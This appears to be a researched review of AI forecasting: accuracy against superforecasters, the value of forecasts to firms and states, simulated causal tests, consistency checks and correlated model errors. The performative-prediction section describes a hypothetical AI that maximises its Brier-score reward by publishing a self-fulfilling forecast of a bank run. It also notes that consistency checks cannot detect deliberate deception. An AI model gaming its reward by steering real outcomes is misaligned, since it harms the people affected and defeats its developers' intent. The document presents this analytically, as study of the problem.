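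Alexander then estimates how good AI might become under three assumptions. He uses a scale on which the Pros score about 35, the best AI forecasters 30 and a perfect forecaster 100.

| Assumed size of AI's lead over the best people | Score | Average probability given to what happens, when the market says 50% | Implied gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.02 |
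| The elite team Samotsvety's lead over other professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.03 |
| Based on the gap between top players and perfect play in chess | 85 | 62% | 0.06 |

The last column assumes that the AI is well calibrated. Even an average of 54% means that the AI's forecast is typically 64% or 36% when the market price is 50%. An advantage that large would be more than twice the largest that Gu and colleagues measured for any model over the price.

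None of the three assumptions measures the real limit. Chess is an especially doubtful comparison because both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. Alexander calls some of his conversions napkin maths and says that Samotsvety chose which results to publish about itself. His estimates illustrate a large gain but don't show how likely it is.

### What scores would settle it

AI forecasters could match top human forecasters whether or not people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If people are near it, AI forecasters should catch up and stop there. Otherwise, they should pass people after being level with them for a while. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench as a reference point that AI systems may exceed.

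If two forecasters have equal Brier scores but disagree, neither has the best achievable score, because the average of their forecasts beats both by a quarter of their mean squared difference. In the spring FutureEval season, the bots and the Pros typically differed by about as much as 50% differs from 60%. Averaging forecasts ten points apart would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025. The room for improvement could be much larger, though, because forecasters who read the same news can agree and still be wrong.

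What a win shows also depends on the opponents. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of dated predictions, includes a question on whether AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. A win over superforecasters working without AI would count. Such a win would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow people to work in teams and use simple tools. A lead in a backtest would not refute them either, because leakage could explain it. For this reason, Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept backtests as conclusive evidence even of parity.

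FutureEval comes closer to a fair test, because the Pros can discuss each question and use AI. Alexander's three estimates correspond to leads of about 4, 6 and 12 points on its head-to-head scale over forecasters who say 50%. The margin of error is roughly four to six points for one season of 99 questions, but it would fall to about two and a half over four seasons. A four-point lead for the bots over four seasons would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their view would gain support if the bots stayed within a point or two of the Pros while the underlying models kept improving.

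Alexander expects a fairly clear answer by mid-2027 and a decisive one a year later. The answer on geopolitics may take longer, because many of FutureEval's questions are about companies and prices, and a lead for the bots on those wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

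## What better forecasts would be worth to firms, AI labs and states

A better forecast is worth something to an organisation only if it changes what the organisation does, so the same gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to one and nothing to another. Firms and governments would gain most from knowing what will happen if they take a particular action, but AI forecasters are less proven on such questions. There is little public evidence that governments rely on AI forecasts, and US intelligence agencies made almost no use of an earlier forecasting programme that seems to have worked.

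### When a better probability changes a decision

Suppose a firm can pay $30,000 to move its stock out of a warehouse before a flood that would destroy $100,000 of it. Moving the stock makes sense if the probability of a flood is above 30%. With a crowd forecast of 25%, the firm would leave the stock where it is. If an AI forecaster's correct estimate is 35%, the firm moves the stock and pays $30,000 instead of losing $35,000 on average, so the AI's forecast is worth $5,000. A correction from 5% to 10% would be worth nothing, even though it doubles the estimated risk, because the firm would leave the stock in place either way.

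In general, let L be the possible loss and t the probability above which the firm should act. If the true probability is p and the forecast is on the wrong side of t, the firm loses L × |p − t| on average. Otherwise the error costs nothing. A large firm makes many such decisions, each with its own threshold. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost of using a forecast q instead of p would be

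L × (p − q)² / 2.

A better Brier score would then be worth half the improvement times the amount at stake. Superforecasters beat the public by 0.025 on ForecastBench, which would be worth $1,250 on a $100,000 decision. The models that beat market prices in Gu and colleagues' study did so by 0.003 to 0.008, which would be worth $150 to $400 on the same decision.

The value of a better forecast varies widely around these averages. Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, quote Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who argues that one percentage point more accuracy would be worth tens of billions of dollars in decisions like the multi-trillion-dollar wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. If Matheny means a one-point correction to a probability, his figure is the best case. On a $1 trillion decision, the correction could be worth up to $10 billion if the government was nearly indifferent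 between its options. If thresholds for acting were evenly spread, the average would be $50 million, still far more than any forecast costs.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

The flood calculation is simple because moving the stock doesn't affect the flood. But most strategic decisions are meant to change the outcome. A company wants to know how much it will sell if it cuts its prices, and a government wants to know what a rival will do if it imposes sanctions. They need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.

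Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the people who use it. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then last into 2027.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad at the time of the election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of staying bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct conditional forecast for a bad economy in 2027 is then 60% if the Democrats win and 35% if the Republicans do, even though the winner has no effect on the economy. The causal forecast is 50% for either party, because that would be the chance of a bad economy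 if a coin toss decided the election.

The usual notation for the conditional probability is P(Y | X), and for the causal one P(Y | do(X)). If Z stands for everything that influences both X and Y, then

P(Y | do(X)) = the sum, over each possible value z, of P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

In the example, Z is the state of the economy at the election, and the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 for either party.

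The forecasting researchers Alexander consulted suggest building causal forecasts this way, by combining many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no background factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people about. AI forecasts for all of them would cost about $8,200, at the $8 that one forecast cost Alexander in July. At least one company already does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method gives a wrong answer if the list of factors omits an important common cause. It also fails if the list includes something the election itself changes, such as tax policy, because holding that constant removes part of the effect.

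Prediction markets can pay out only on events that people can observe, so they can't offer causal forecasts, but AI companies can at least sell them. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one tool for conditions outside their control and another for their own choices, such as which supplier to pick.

### Testing conditional forecasts in simulated worlds

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. Alexander reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expect this to improve gradually as models get better, and think current systems are still worse than top superforecasters.

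Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which rival civilizations build cities and fight wars. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, proposed a similar test in 2017.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried a first version of this in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They changed one civilization's government or gave it 500 extra gold, then asked language models to forecast the altered game. Each of the nine models they compared was more accurate on average when told about the change, by 0.013 to 0.062. They describe these trials as demonstrations.

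A larger version followed in November. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), also in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused eight games and continued each one 1,000 times with different random events to get a good estimate of each outcome's true probability. They asked 24 models for forecasts, revealed one thing that would happen later in the game, and asked again. When the new fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals, and only seven models improved.

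None of the 24 models did as well as a baseline that ignored the new fact and used the event's average frequency in other games. The baseline's squared error was 0.064, while the models' averaged 0.119. But the models had not seen the other games, and they also did worse than the same kind of baseline on ordinary questions. Someone who knew the true starting probabilities and ignored the new fact would have had a squared error of only 0.015. Most of the models' error therefore probably came from their poor grasp of how Freeciv games develop, and much less from how they handled the new fact.

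The models did better with a simulated epidemic. The researchers told them that 25%, 50% or 90% of a population of 5,000 would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would then catch the disease. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. But this causal question is easy, because the prompt states exactly what the vaccine does. A forecaster of elections and the economy would have to work out whether something is a cause or a symptom of something else.

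Forecasting errors can lead firms and governments to buy too much protection or too little. In a simulated city, the models overestimated rare events, giving average probabilities of 5% to 30% to events that happened 1.5% of the time. A firm that relied on any model's average forecast would have paid 3% of the potential loss to prevent such an event, when prevention was worth only 1.5%. The models made the opposite mistake with quantities that can grow quickly. In a test on historical US measles data, cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75% quantile 82% of the time instead of 25%. A health department that planned its hospital beds around that quantile would usually have run short. Better models may not fix this, since *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of fast-growing series that could suddenly change course.

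### Cheap forecasts for ordinary business decisions

The cheaper a forecast is, the more decisions can justify buying one. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to produce Alexander's $8 forecast on whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, and it cited 212 sources. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks.

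If a $10,000 panel of forecasters or an $8 AI forecast would improve a firm's Brier score by 0.025 over its own guess, the forecast is worth about 1.25% of the amount at stake. The panel pays for itself when more than $800,000 is at stake, and most firms make few decisions that large. The AI forecast pays for itself above $640, so a company could get one for whether each of its thousands of suppliers will deliver on time, or whether each job candidate will accept an offer.

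But the gain of 0.025 comes from public questions and may not carry over to a firm's own. A purchasing manager who has just spoken to a supplier knows things that no web search will find. The AI would need access to the firm's emails and records to compete, and the firm would have to collect its own past forecasts and outcomes to check whether the AI was any better. Some companies sell systems built for this. Lightning Rod Labs, for example, adapts its forecasting models to customers' private data, according to its press release *Lightning Rod Labs Assessed ‘Awardable’ for Department of Defense work* in Journal of Cyber Policy.

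### Traders and AI labs

Investors have the most direct use for a better forecast, since they can bet on it before others have the same tool. At least one large fund, Bridgewater, has built such a system, the AIA Forecaster, but that doesn't show that the fund trades on it or profits from it. The other public evidence is mostly what startup founders say about their own returns.

AI labs could have an advantage that funds lack, because they can use new models before releasing them. Metaculus estimates that new models gain 0.9 points a month, so a lab with a model six months ahead of the public ones would have a lead of about five points. That is roughly the gap that Alexander estimated in July between the best AI forecasters and the Pros. The lab would also need a good scaffold. If Metaculus is right that a good scaffold adds as much as nine months of progress, a lab with a six-month lead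 but no such scaffold would do worse than a startup that had built one around the best public model.

There seems to be no public evidence that any lab uses unreleased models to trade or to plan its strategy. If a lab did make money this way, outsiders would find it hard to tell the model's forecasting skill from the lab's inside knowledge. A lab knows when it will release its next product, and that alone could help it predict competitors' share prices.

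### What governments are known to use

Intelligence agencies want earlier warning of wars and coups. Earlier warning can also make protection cheaper, so governments should act at lower probabilities. For example, sending embassy staff home on ordinary flights two weeks before a possible crisis is justified at a much lower risk than a military airlift would be.

In a call that closed in August 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited companies to build a system that warns of conflict up to two weeks ahead instead of a few days. The system would transcribe local radio in regions where little news reaches the internet, and combine it with a record of past events. DARPA wants to raise precision, the share of warnings that come true, from about 80% to 90%, which would cut false alarms from about 20 to 10 per hundred warnings. DARPA notes that a system can have high precision and still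 miss most conflicts. One that gave ten warnings a year, nine of them correct, would reach the target even if it missed fifty other conflicts.

Companies are already selling tools of this kind. In late October 2026 the US firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, which uses local data to estimate the risk of protests and conflict in a country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). Lightning Rod Labs has won a place on a list of suppliers the Pentagon can buy from, but that doesn't mean it has made a sale.

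The most striking success dates from 2021, when a contractor called Rhombus Power gave a US government client an 80% probability of a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine four months before it happened, according to Fortune (2024). One correct warning is weak evidence of skill unless we know how many of the company's other warnings were wrong.

The CIA's announcements are about analysis more generally. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). They would draft judgments, check reports against the agency's standards and point out trends, but Ellis said they would not "do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, 2026).

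Governments may use AI forecasts much more than is publicly known. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation published in November, found that intelligence agencies use advanced AI almost entirely in secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence against such use.

### Opponents who hide and adapt

An enemy, unlike a hurricane, tries to mislead the people forecasting it. *ForecastBench-Sim* acknowledges that the skill it measures may not carry over to human opponents who adapt, because the rival civilizations in its games follow fixed rules.

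*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, warns that foreign security services could use crime-prediction software to work out where CIA officers will operate. Suppose an officer can meet an agent at either of two places and uses the better one 70% of the time. A surveillance team that has learned this habit, but can watch only one place, will catch 70% of the meetings. If the officer starts choosing by coin toss, the team will catch only half, however good its forecasting is.

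The forecast still has some value to the surveillance team because the officer now has to use the worse place half the time. Similarly, a government that knows its rival is watching for signs of war can move troops at random or stage false preparations, but both cost money.

The article also predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise. That would most harm forecasters that depend on public sources. If a hostile government learned that a warning system monitored local radio, it could pay for misleading broadcasts. People can be misled too, but a deception that works on one copy of an AI system will probably work on every copy.

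### What is left when everyone has the forecast

Some of the gain from a good forecast depends on other people not having it. Returns from trading stocks on language models' reading of the news fell quickly, and small prediction markets ran out of easy profits. The same can happen with insurance. If the crowd puts the chance of a flood at 25%, an insurer might charge $25,000 to cover $100,000 of goods in a warehouse. A firm that knows the chance is 35% gains $10,000 on average by buying the policy, until the insurer gets the same forecast and raises the price to $35,000. But moving the goods out of the warehouse saves just as much when everyone has the forecast.

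| Use of a correct forecast | Gain once others have it too |
|---|---|
| Buying a mispriced share | Little or none |
| Buying underpriced insurance | None, once the insurer raises its price |
| Moving stock before a flood | The same as before |
| Watching an opponent | Whatever it costs the opponent to become unpredictable |

Specialised AI forecasters seem to be only months ahead of ordinary chatbots. Alexander estimated the lead at nine to twelve months in July and about six in November. The startups that build scaffolds have little protection against larger companies copying their work, so a firm that buys a startup's forecasts can't count on a lasting advantage over its competitors.

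A lab could keep an advantage for longer than any one model's lead lasts. If it always keeps its best model to itself for six months, it has a new lead each time it loses the old one. Private data could also give a lasting advantage, because a bank that sees millions of customers' payments can give its AI evidence that no competitor can buy. The case for a lasting advantage is therefore strongest for organisations that control something scarce, such as an unreleased model or a large private data set, and weakest for those that only subscribe to a forecasting service.

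### Accurate forecasts that agencies ignored

An organisation that has better forecasts may not use them. From 2010 the US intelligence community ran an internal prediction market on its classified network, in which officials traded points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. IARPA also paid for the forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) found that these efforts had almost no effect on intelligence reports. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market, and none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the kind of forecasts that the tournament produced.

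The National Intelligence Council, which produces the government's main intelligence estimates, took over the market and then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that its job was to research new methods, not to run them, and funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the obstacles. Of these, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics; for example, experts who had built careers on their knowledge of a region had little reason to promote a rival source. Another 56% said that decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities, and 48% said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Difficulty of use and lack of transparency were mentioned by only 8% each. The sample was small and consisted of people who already knew the programmes, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

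There was some reason to doubt the market's accuracy. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, questioned the study behind the claim that the market beat traditional reports. So that the reports could be scored, five analysts who hadn't written them turned them into probabilities after stating their own forecasts.

AI would remove only some of the obstacles to using forecasts. A language model can explain its forecast and answer a new question in minutes, but few of the people interviewed thought the main problem was that forecasts were opaque or inconvenient. Building AI into the software analysts already use, as the CIA plans to do, could help more because nobody would have to adopt a separate programme, but it wouldn't make a minister more interested in whether a risk is 25% or 35%.

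Alexander thinks people may accept a figure like 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, but doubts that politicians will take much notice. Alexander wasn't persuaded to change course either when two AI forecasters gave low odds to a goal that Alexander's political movement was putting much of its money into. The goal was a US–China treaty to slow AI, with a particular kind of verification, and the forecasters put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. Continuing may still be reasonable, because a project with a 1% chance of success is worth attempting if success would be worth more than a hundred times the cost and the money has no better use.

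An organisation that replaces its own forecasting with a machine's also loses the benefits of doing the work itself. Harford argues that planning exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Philip Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised.

### Private and shared forecasting tools

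In July, FutureSearch was open to anyone and gave new users enough free credit for a few questions, while Preseen's system was available only to invited testers. Charities and small countries could also use forecasts like these if they stay cheap and public, but owners who keep the best ones private can profit at other people's expense. Harford worries that some of the world's most powerful companies might control highly accurate forecasts, since people often make predictions to influence what happens. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank, and the company that published it might have bet on the failure.

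In a memo for the incoming administration in 2025, Turan and colleagues proposed that US intelligence agencies return to crowd forecasting. Turan was chief executive of Metaculus, which could benefit from such a programme. The programme would give officials a shared forecast to argue over, but it would face the obstacles that made the earlier market fail.

Alexander proposes that AI forecasters from many companies bet against one another in public prediction markets. People who distrust a particular company's AI, or suspect a government of interfering with it, could then rely on the market price instead. AI would also make markets practical on far more questions, since an $8 forecast can pay for itself even where little money is at stake. But by Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, someone who wanted accurate prices on unpopular questions might still have to subsidise those markets.

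Public prediction markets would be most useful for events that affect many people, such as epidemics and wars. They would be less useful for strategy, because they can't settle causal questions and because asking a question can give away a plan. A company that opened a market on whether a rival would accept its takeover bid would be announcing the bid. Asking an AI forecaster privately avoids this, but the company that runs the forecaster may still be able to see the question.

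## Checking and relying on a forecaster better than people

A company that asks an AI forecaster about a rival usually has to decide how far to trust the answer long before it learns the outcome. Before outcomes are known, researchers can check whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other. Language models that contradict themselves less have tended to forecast better, but even a perfectly consistent forecaster can be wrong. Relying on forecasts also creates problems, because a published forecast can change the event it predicts, and systems built on similar models can all make the same mistake.

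### What a track record leaves untested

FutureSearch's system gave Scott Alexander an estimate of 7% for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody can score these answers for fourteen years. The systems' records come mostly from questions that resolve within months, and a forecaster can do well on those by assuming that most things will stay as they are, an assumption that fails much more often over fourteen years.

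Conditional forecasts, on which AI systems have been weaker, are hard to score because the condition often never comes true. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters. The chance that none happens is 37% if the forecaster is right, and still 13% if the true chance of each is 2%. Seeing no disasters is therefore weak evidence that the true chance is 1% rather than 2%.

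### Finding contradictions without waiting

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing whether a system's answers obey rules that any correct set of answers must obey. For example, someone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Researchers have used several such rules:

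- The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.
- Rewording a question doesn't change the answer.
- A forecast of the 100-metre world record can't get slower in later years.
- The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B. This follows from Bayes' rule.

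If a forecaster breaks one of these rules, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Contradictory forecasts can cost money, as contradictory prices did on Polymarket. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, and will trade $1 contracts at those prices. A bettor can sell the forecaster both contracts for $1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the bettor pays $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

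A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is free of contradictions exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of contracts traded. In the example, the bettor makes 10 cents by trading $2 of contracts, or 5 cents per dollar. This measure also equals the smallest change that would remove the contradiction. Here, each probability would move by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

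### How often language models contradict themselves

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions, most of them about events years away. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
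| Records and totals over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the older model on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both questions cut its violations of the first rule to 2.9%, but its violations on reworded questions rose to 17.3%.

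A system can be far better than people and still fail consistency checks. Leela Chess Zero plays chess at a superhuman level, but when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored boards in ways that didn't affect the game, Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances sometimes changed drastically. Such large errors were rare in random positions, but a program that searched for positions likely to cause them found up to nine times as many. People who test a very good forecaster may likewise have to search for its contradictions, because random questions will reveal few.

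Current language models contradict themselves when they estimate probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a share rising or falling by a given amount the next day, and put each question in a separate session. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions ranged from 0.002 for an open-weight OpenAI model to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make Mistral Small 3.2's answers consistent, some would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points.

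Even the most consistent model contradicted itself more when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much more when the user guessed "around 70%". The contradictions almost disappeared when it answered all 14 questions together, so they seem to come mainly from answering each question separately. Most users ask only one question, so they would never see the contradictions.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked this model about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. Its forecasts for those days were three to four times as inconsistent as its forecasts for the next day. They could measure this inconsistency immediately, but no one can score the longest forecasts until 2035.

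### Does consistency predict accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models with different prompts. They compared how well the models' forecasts followed ten consistency rules with how accurate the models were on questions that had already resolved. Inconsistency correlated with Brier score at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with Brier score at only 0.38 and 0.55, so consistency was a better guide to accuracy than general ability was.

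Some rules were much more informative than others. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities, and from −0.36 to 0.67 for a rule about an event and its opposite. A forecaster can pass the second rule by answering 50% to everything, which requires no knowledge of the events.

Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their 15 models. But the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

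Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make a forecast better. In the earlier example, changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But if the event happens, 0.6 was a better forecast of it than 0.55. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its contradictions in this way. It became more consistent on the rules they corrected for, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

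Yuan and colleagues had more success with a small model trained to reconcile related forecasts, which cut contradictions by 82% to 90%. It also improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when it couldn't read the forecaster's reasoning. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. It may be easier to make forecasts consistent by improving their accuracy than the reverse, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a forecaster on outcomes also made it more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency.

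Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster that is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% would pass all of these checks. A more plausible forecaster could also pass while being dangerously wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of a severe pandemic within ten years at 4% when the truth is 20%, and keeps all its related answers consistent with the 4%. No check of this kind would detect the error or distinguish it from deliberate deception. Passing is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy, and weaker still if developers have trained the system to pass, although failing a check does prove an error.

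Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone can run the checks on a forecaster today and score its forecasts when the questions resolve. Comparing the two would show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years as well as over a few months.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence their own outcome, such as a forecast of a bank failure that starts a run. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes a probability p of a run on a bank. Readers react to it, and the true probability becomes

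p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. If the newspaper publishes 10%, few depositors worry and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, so many withdraw their money that the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but publishing 90% probably destroys the bank.

Suppose the developers reward the AI for a low Brier score. Its expected score is 0.09 with either of those forecasts. But if it publishes 100%, the true chance of a run rises to about 95% and its expected score falls to 0.054, the best it can get. An AI that learned to maximise its reward would therefore announce that a run was certain. That forecast would cause most of the risk and still overstate it. This could happen without the developers intending any harm, because the reward favours outcomes that are easy to predict.

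Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a suitable rule can keep forecasts as close to the truth as its designers want. But the rule has to penalise errors near some probabilities far more than near others, and it still favours one extreme when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee such accuracy.

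Developers could instead train the AI to match its forecasts to what happened, without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. They would publish a forecast, observe how often bank runs follow, move the forecast towards that frequency and repeat. In the bank example, an AI that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the starting point determines whether a run is likely. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. An AI would then gain little by making an event easier to predict, since its rival could predict it more easily too.

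Training on past events also avoids the problem, because the AI's forecasts cannot have affected them. That protection would weaken if developers trained a widely read forecaster on how its own published forecasts turned out.

Publishing a forecast can make it false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about COVID-19. If the published chance of a wave is above 50%, people take precautions and there is no wave. Otherwise, they take no precautions and there is a wave. No single published probability can be right, but a forecaster can correctly say that there will be a wave without precautions and none with them.

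Economists proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, according to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026). The COVID-19 example has no correct forecast because behaviour changes suddenly at a forecast of 50%.

These effects also make it harder to judge a forecaster by outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes students who receive extra help because a model predicts that they may not graduate. If the help works, the prediction looks wrong, so a forecaster whose warnings prevent disasters could score worse than one whose warnings nobody reads.

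### When people ignore good forecasts or trust bad ones

Alexander rejected the forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for the US–China AI treaty that his movement supports. His reasons in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* are that the question was probably outside the range that AI forecasters are good at, and that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI better than superforecasters have. These are fair reasons to distrust the exact figures, but they don't show that the true chance is much higher, because forecasters who underestimate AI progress could misjudge a treaty in either direction. Alexander admits that it looks bad to predict that other people will stubbornly distrust AI forecasters and then reject them "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

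One way to avoid this is to decide which kinds of questions to trust a forecaster on before seeing its answers. Another is to ask for the steps behind its forecast. For example, the forecaster might give a 10% chance of any treaty to slow AI, and a 10% chance that such a treaty would use the kind of verification Alexander has in mind. He could then say which step he disagreed with and look for evidence about it.

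Other people also reject good advice from machines. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews research showing that people often prefer their own or another person's judgment even when they know the algorithm is more accurate and ignoring it costs them money. Experts tend to do this more. The review also describes shoppers who relied too heavily on an algorithm's recommendations and bought worse products.

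The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) suggests that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't need personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer people, by about half a standard deviation. Forecasting a war doesn't need personal treatment, so acceptance may depend mostly on whether people believe the AI is better. Alexander expects familiar brands to help persuade them. But people could then trust a brand known for predicting elections on questions about 2040, where it has no record.

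In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave a company's AI a weight of 0.65 when they revised their own forecasts. If their first guess was 100 and the AI's forecast was 120, they would typically have moved to 113. They gave a weight of 0.55 to both a personal AI and a human expert, but the uncertainty is too large to show that they treated the three advisers differently. The right weight depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person, so 0.65 could be too low for an AI much better at forecasting than its user.

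People may also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. Researchers had told one assistant to forecast carefully and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. People using either one forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than people using a weaker model that gave no numbers. Without one unusual question, the careful assistant's advantage was 41% and the overconfident one's was 29%. Flawed advice can therefore still help, but users whose forecasts improve may not realise that the assistant has a serious fault.

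An organisation could find out whether its staff rely on the AI too much or too little by recording their first forecast, the AI's forecast and the final decision. If the staff do worse when they override the AI, they are overriding it too often.

### Many models, similar mistakes

The two AI systems and the superforecaster gave Alexander similar answers about colds. Their agreement would be reassuring if they had judged independently, but forecasters who use the same sources and similar models can agree because they share an error.

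If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With r at 0.7, ten forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. No number of additional forecasters can raise this above 1/r, or 1.43.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured these correlations for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, though the formula gives 1.2. Other research has found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

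The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors overstates how many mistakes they share. Spiro defines an error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so two perfect forecasters who both give 50% to every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors. Chance in the outcomes therefore explains some of the correlation. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

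*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes on exam questions with known answers. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of forecasts, better models will be less useful for checking one another.

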